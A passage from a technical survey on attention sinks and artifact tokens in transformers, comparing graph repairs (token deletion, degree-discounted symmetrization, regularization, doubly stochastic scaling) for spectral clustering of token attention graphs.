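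A reduction of that size would help clustering. If two groups were connected only through the sink, reducing the sink share from 46.7% to 4.8% would lower the normalized cut value for separating them from about 0.49 to 0.05. The benefit may not extend to vision transformers, where gating increased broadcast sinks.

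## Deleting or reweighting hubs in the graph

Analysts can also leave the model unchanged and repair the graph by deleting the artifact tokens and sinks, or by reweighting the edges so that no token has an outsized degree. The four available repairs differ in whether they help against a hub, an isolated cluster or both.

### Finding the tokens and deleting them

Deleting hub tokens requires a rule for choosing them. The most common rule is a norm threshold, but the cutoff depends on the model and on which vector the analyst measures. In *Improving Image Clustering with Artifacts Attenuation via Inference-Time Attention Engineering*, Nakamura, Nozawa and colleagues (2024) studied the base DINOv2 model, whose output norms form a single group. The norms of its last-layer queries formed two groups, and the patches in the smaller group received far more attention than the rest. The team's threshold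 scan suggests that those patches had the lower query norms, so selecting patches with high query norms would have picked the wrong ones.

Ranking tokens by norm avoids the need to set a fixed norm cutoff. *SinkPruner* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats the 1% of image tokens with the highest norms as outliers in every model. In an image with 900 patches, this rule removes nine tokens. The earlier example of that size had 21 artifact tokens, so 12 would remain. In a model without artifact tokens, the rule would remove nine ordinary patches.

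An analyst can also rank tokens by the attention they receive and remove the highest-ranked ones. This catches sinks with ordinary norms, but it may remove a patch that attracts attention because of its content.

Artifact tokens that the deletion misses do the most harm when they are isolated. In the earlier TokenCut example with 20 artifact tokens, deleting 19 would not be enough, because cutting off the last one would still have a lower value than cutting out the object. Missing some hub tokens does less harm, because every deleted token removes its share of the unwanted edge weight. Deleting an ordinary patch by mistake usually does little harm, so a threshold that deletes too many tokens is safer than one that deletes too few.

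After deleting a sink from an attention graph, the analyst can rescale the remaining rows to sum to one, as with registers. This gives every token the same outgoing degree but magnifies weak attention. If 98% of a token's attention goes to the sink, rescaling multiplies its other weights by 50, including any noise. Without rescaling, such a token has a low degree and little influence on the cut.

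The deleted patches still need segment labels. Each can take the most common label among its labeled neighbors in the image, starting from the outer patches where several deleted ones touch. This should usually give the right label, since artifact tokens tend to form in patches that resemble their neighbors. This step should come before TokenCut selects a connected region, because a hole could split the object in two. In text, a beginning-of-text marker has no topic and can stay unlabeled.

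Deletion cannot repair the fixed feature directions that Lin and colleagues found, because those directions affect every patch.

### Degree-discounted symmetrization

Satuluri and Parthasarathy designed a repair for hubs in 2011, with web pages and citations in mind. As the survey *Clustering and Community Detection in Directed Networks* (2013) explains, they grouped nodes that have similar links, even if the nodes don't link to each other. If A is the matrix of directed edges, AAᵀ measures how many targets two nodes share and AᵀA how many sources they share. A popular target makes almost all nodes look similar, so the method discounts each shared node by its degree:

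B = Dₒᵤₜ^(−α) A Dᵢₙ^(−β) Aᵀ Dₒᵤₜ^(−α)

C = Dᵢₙ^(−β) Aᵀ Dₒᵤₜ^(−α) A Dᵢₙ^(−β)

The new undirected graph is B + C. Dₒᵤₜ and Dᵢₙ are diagonal matrices of outgoing and incoming degrees. Setting α = β = 0.5 worked best in practice.

These exponents are too weak for long attention matrices. Every token's outgoing degree is one, so a sink with column sum c adds sᵢsⱼ/√c to the similarity in B between two tokens that give it shares sᵢ and sⱼ of their attention. Suppose 1,000 tokens each give the sink 60% of their attention and spread the rest evenly over their own group of 500. The sink adds about 0.0147 to the similarity of any two tokens, while all the targets shared by two tokens in the same group add only 0.0005 in total. With β = 1, the sink would add 0.0006 and the shared targets 0.0008.

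The method does not help with an isolated cluster either, because artifact tokens that link only to one another also share targets only with one another.

Two other weaknesses matter less for attention. Sun and Parthasarathy (2018), in *Symmetrization for Embedding Directed Graphs*, point out that the method misses nodes whose common targets are more than one step away. The softmax gives every permitted pair some weight, so this matters mainly if the analyst removes weak edges. In *Parametrized Power-Iteration Clustering for Directed Graphs* (2022), methods that first symmetrize the graph did much worse when clusters differed strongly in outgoing degree. Attention fixes every token's outgoing degree at one, but deleting a sink without rescaling the rows makes the degrees vary again.

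### Adding a constant to every edge

Regularized spectral clustering adds a weight of τ/N to every pair of nodes, where N is the number of nodes. Zhang and Rohe show what this does to the conductance of a set S that has the smaller volume:

CoreCut(S) = (cut(S) + τ|S||Sᶜ|/N) / (vol(S) + τ|S|)

Here |S| is the number of nodes in the set and |Sᶜ| is the number outside it. For a small, isolated set with average degree d, the value is about τ/(d + τ). It is close to zero when τ = 0 and rises toward one as τ grows. The value for a large set with a high average degree changes much less when τ is moderate.

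Raising the floor weight suits the isolated cluster in TokenCut's graph. Increasing it from 0.00001 to 0.001 raises the cut value for the 20 artifact tokens from 0.0004 to 0.042, just above the object's 0.039. But TokenCut would still draw its box around an artifact token, because the entries of the second eigenvector remain about twice as large on the artifact tokens as on the object.

A common choice is to set τ to the average degree, about 562 in this example, which adds 0.62 to every edge. The cut values are then 0.95 for the artifact tokens and 0.68 for the object. The eigenvector's entries are 1.00 on the object, 0.30 on the artifact tokens and −0.19 on the background, so TokenCut picks the object.

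Zhang and Rohe prove that the constant τ works if it is large enough compared with the average degree in the unwanted group and small enough compared with the average degree in the wanted group. They note that these bounds are hard to use in practice because the analyst doesn't know the groups in advance. *Impact of regularization on Spectral Clustering* reports that results stop changing once τ is large enough, so the exact value may not matter much.

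The constant τ does little against a hub because it mainly penalizes small sets, and the wrong cut may put many tokens on each side. A hub can also distort the choice of τ. *Revisiting Degree-Corrected Spectral Clustering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods, including SCORE+, which typically sets τ to a tenth of the maximum degree. With 1,000 tokens and a sink share of 60%, the sink's degree is about 300, so τ would be about 30, more than 40 times the average degree of the other tokens. The paper also proposes a separate correction for each node, repeatedly averaged over its neighbors, but developed for general networks rather than for attention.

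### Doubly stochastic scaling

A matrix is doubly stochastic if every row and every column sums to one. For a symmetric graph, the analyst looks for positive factors xᵢ such that

Σⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼxⱼ = 1 for every i

The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm alternately rescales the rows and columns of the graph's weight matrix until each sums to one. Every node then has degree one, so no hub remains. *Doubly-Stochastic Normalization of the Gaussian Kernel is Robust to Heteroskedastic Noise* (2020) gives conditions under which the scaling factors exist and are unique. *Doubly Stochastic Subspace Clustering* (2020) cites many studies in which this scaling improved spectral clustering, and notes that it makes the choice between Laplacian normalizations irrelevant.

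In a graph of raw dot products, the scaling removes the effect of vector length. A patch with 7.5 times the norm gets a factor xᵢ that is 7.5 times smaller, so the result is the same as scaling the graph of cosines.

In an attention matrix, the scaling removes any advantage that a key has equally with all queries. After scaling, the sink can receive an average of only 1/N of each token's attention when there are N tokens, so the limit becomes stricter as the input grows. Differences between tokens partly survive, so a token that attended to the sink more than others did will still do so.

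An isolated cluster also survives scaling. Each of the 20 artifact tokens in TokenCut's graph gets a degree of one, but nearly all of that weight stays inside the cluster, so the cut separating it from the rest of the graph would have a value of about 0.0001. LOST becomes unusable after scaling because it chooses its seed by the lowest degree, and all the degrees are now equal.

Causal attention cannot be scaled directly so that every row and column sums to one. Only the last token attends to the last token, so that entry would have to equal one, and the rest of its row would have to be zero. The same argument then applies to the token before it, and so on, until no attention between different tokens is left. *HSC* (2017) gives the general condition, total support, which a causal matrix fails if it has any attention between different tokens. Averaging the attention in both directions before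 scaling avoids the problem.

Researchers have scaled attention in vision transformers, which have no causal mask. In *CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) applied the Sinkhorn algorithm to CLIP's attention and averaged the result with its transpose. They used the resulting graph to spread a rough map of an object class to similar patches, but did not partition it. *Frozen CLIP* (2024) uses the same normalization to refine such maps. Neither paper measures what the scaling does to a sink.

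### The repairs on one small graph

A graph with nine tokens shows how the repairs differ. Eight tokens are split evenly between two topics, and the ninth is a sink. In each topic, two tokens give the sink 90% of their attention and two give it 10%. These eight tokens each spread 70% of their remaining attention evenly over their own topic, including themselves, and 30% over the other topic. The sink gives 10% of its attention to each of the other eight tokens and 20% to itself. Averaging the attention in both directions gives the sink a degree of 2.6 and every other token a degree of 0.8.

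The correct cut separates the topics, while the competing cut separates tokens that attend strongly to the sink from those that attend weakly. In the table, the sink is on whichever side gives the lower value. The constant uses τ = 1, which is the average degree. The doubly stochastic version scales the attention before averaging it.

| Graph | Ncut between topics | Ncut between strong and weak sink attention | What the second eigenvector separates |
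|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.87 | 0.68 | Strong and weak sink attention |
| Sink deleted, rows rescaled | 0.60 | 1.00 | Topics |
| Degree-discounted | 0.91 | 0.63 | Strong and weak sink attention |
| Constant added to every edge | 0.93 | 0.84 | Strong and weak sink attention |
| Doubly stochastic | 0.70 | 0.90 | Topics |

Deletion recovers the topics most clearly. Doubly stochastic scaling also recovers them, although the four tokens with strong sink attention still direct 24% of their attention to the sink.

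Degree discounting lowers the sink's degree to 2.4, between the degrees of the two kinds of ordinary token (1.8 and 2.8), so the sink is no longer a hub. The partition is still wrong, because the four tokens that attend strongly to the sink are now linked to one another by that shared target. Raising both exponents to 1 doesn't change the cut given by the eigenvector.

### Tests on transformers

No study appears to have partitioned a graph of transformer tokens before and after any of these repairs. Researchers have deleted or weakened sinks and scaled attention, but for other purposes. Degree discounting seems to be untested on transformers, and the only constant in use is the tiny minimum edge weight in TokenCut.

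Nakamura and colleagues weakened artifacts while DINOv2 was running. In the last layer, they lowered the class token's attention score for every artifact to its lowest score for any patch, then applied the softmax as usual. They grouped whole images by running k-means on the class token's output, so the test doesn't directly measure how well the method segments an image.

| Data set | Original accuracy (%) | Artifacts weakened (%) |
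|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.63 | 84.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.26 | 65.02 |
| STL-10 | 75.65 | 82.76 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67.81 | 68.23 |

These figures are for the base model. Only STL-10 improved by more than a point, and the gain on CIFAR-10 was smaller than the standard error of either score.

Two other results suggest that artifacts explain only part of the gain. When the team varied the threshold on CIFAR-100, accuracy peaked at a setting that weakened some ordinary patches as well as all the artifacts. In models trained with registers, weakening attention to the registers brought an average gain of 1.56 points, compared with 1.43 for the original models. The patches in the models with registers had no artifacts, so the class token may benefit from receiving less from any sink.

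SinkPruner reduces the number of image tokens that a multimodal model processes. It averages the highest-norm 1% of them into one token. It then selects some of the remaining tokens because they receive much attention from the class token, and others because they differ from those already chosen. Of these, it keeps the ones most relevant to the user's question. When SinkPruner reduced 576 tokens to 64, LLaVA-1.5 kept 96.5% of its average performance, compared with 93.2% for VisionZip, an earlier method that relies on the class token's attention. Filtering out the high-norm tokens before running VisionZip improved its results by 0.9 to 2.6 points.

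On MME, a test of perception and reasoning, the model scored 1,705.6 when the high-norm tokens stayed among the candidates, 1,737.0 when SinkPruner dropped them and 1,754.1 when it averaged them into one token. The averaged token may carry a little useful information, which would fit the probe results on artifact tokens. This comparison also can't rule out that the language model benefits from having a sink among the image tokens.

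### Keeping the sink as a landmark

*ASAP* takes the opposite approach and uses the sink to find the background. Artifact tokens usually form in plain background, so patches that exchange information in much the same way as the sink are probably background too. The method works in these steps:

1. Average the attention heads in each layer and mix the result equally with the identity matrix, so that half of each token's weight stays in place.
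2. Multiply these matrices layer by layer, and stop when one patch's column sum exceeds 7.
3. Take as the sink the patch with the largest weight in the class token's row.
4. Measure each token's diffusion distance to the sink, which is the length of the difference between their two rows.
5. Divide the range of distances into six equal bands, and average the tokens in the nearest band into one.

On ImageNet, this lowered DeiT-Base's accuracy only from 81.80% to 81.68% and raised the number of images it processed per second by 48%. Accuracy was 77.64% with a random patch as the landmark, which is strong evidence that the sink's location is informative. Using the attention of a single layer instead of the accumulated matrix gave 79.43%. LLaVA-1.5 kept 98.5% of its average score with 128 of 576 image tokens.

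The method assumes that the sink forms on the background, and it does worse when the sink forms on the object instead. This is why accuracy fell by 0.56 points in the tenth of ImageNet images with the least background, compared with 0.14 points overall. On a sample of questions about images, accuracy fell by 6.1 points for questions about text and 5.7 for color, but by less than 2 for existence, counting or position.

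ASAP can't replace a cut between objects or topics, because it orders tokens along a single scale. In the nine-token graph, one layer of its walk puts tokens with strong sink attention at a distance of 0.50 from the sink and the others at 0.77, regardless of topic. This division, which also spoiled the normalized cut, can be an error or a useful signal depending on what the analyst wants to find. The published tests measure classification and question answering, not how well the nearest band matches the true background.

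### What a cleaned partition shows

Deleting a sink from the graph does not change the model, where tokens still attend to the sink, so the cleaned graph leaves out a route that information could take. In the nine-token example, a token that attends strongly to the sink puts only 3% of its attention directly on the other topic, but the two-layer path through the sink has a weight of 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%.

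How much information passes between tokens through a sink depends on the type of sink. The first token of a causal language model attends only to itself, so it can't pass information from one later token to another. A do-nothing sink passes on almost no information. Deleting either kind makes the graph more faithful. A broadcast sink in a vision transformer can collect information from all patches and return it to them, although Fesser and colleagues found that most of what it sends is the same for every image.

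A cleaner partition is also weak evidence that the deleted tokens caused the problem, since Nakamura's threshold scan suggests that deleting other tokens might help too. One control is to delete the same number of random tokens, many times over. In images, half of these trials should delete only plain background patches, because artifact tokens are common there. The analyst can then count how many of the remaining tokens change sides after each deletion. If random deletion moves as many tokens as deleting the artifacts does, the original partition was unstable for some other reason.

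Another control would adapt Zhang and Rohe's test, which hid half of a network's edges. The analyst could remove the sink from all attention heads, compute the partition from half of them, and measure its cut value in the other half. A low value there would show that the groups do not come from just a few heads.

Only an intervention on the model can show whether the groups are separate in its computation. One test is to replace the value vectors of a few tokens in one group with averages over many inputs and measure how much the other tokens change in the next layers. If the groups are separate, the change should be larger inside the group than outside it, by a wider margin than for random groups of the same sizes. The sink should stay in place during the test, because removing it can disrupt the whole network.

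A separate test should replace the sink's value vector with the one it has on another input. If the other tokens' representations barely change, the deleted route carried little input-specific information. If they change a lot, the model's groups are connected through the sink, and the cleaned graph makes them look more separate than they are.
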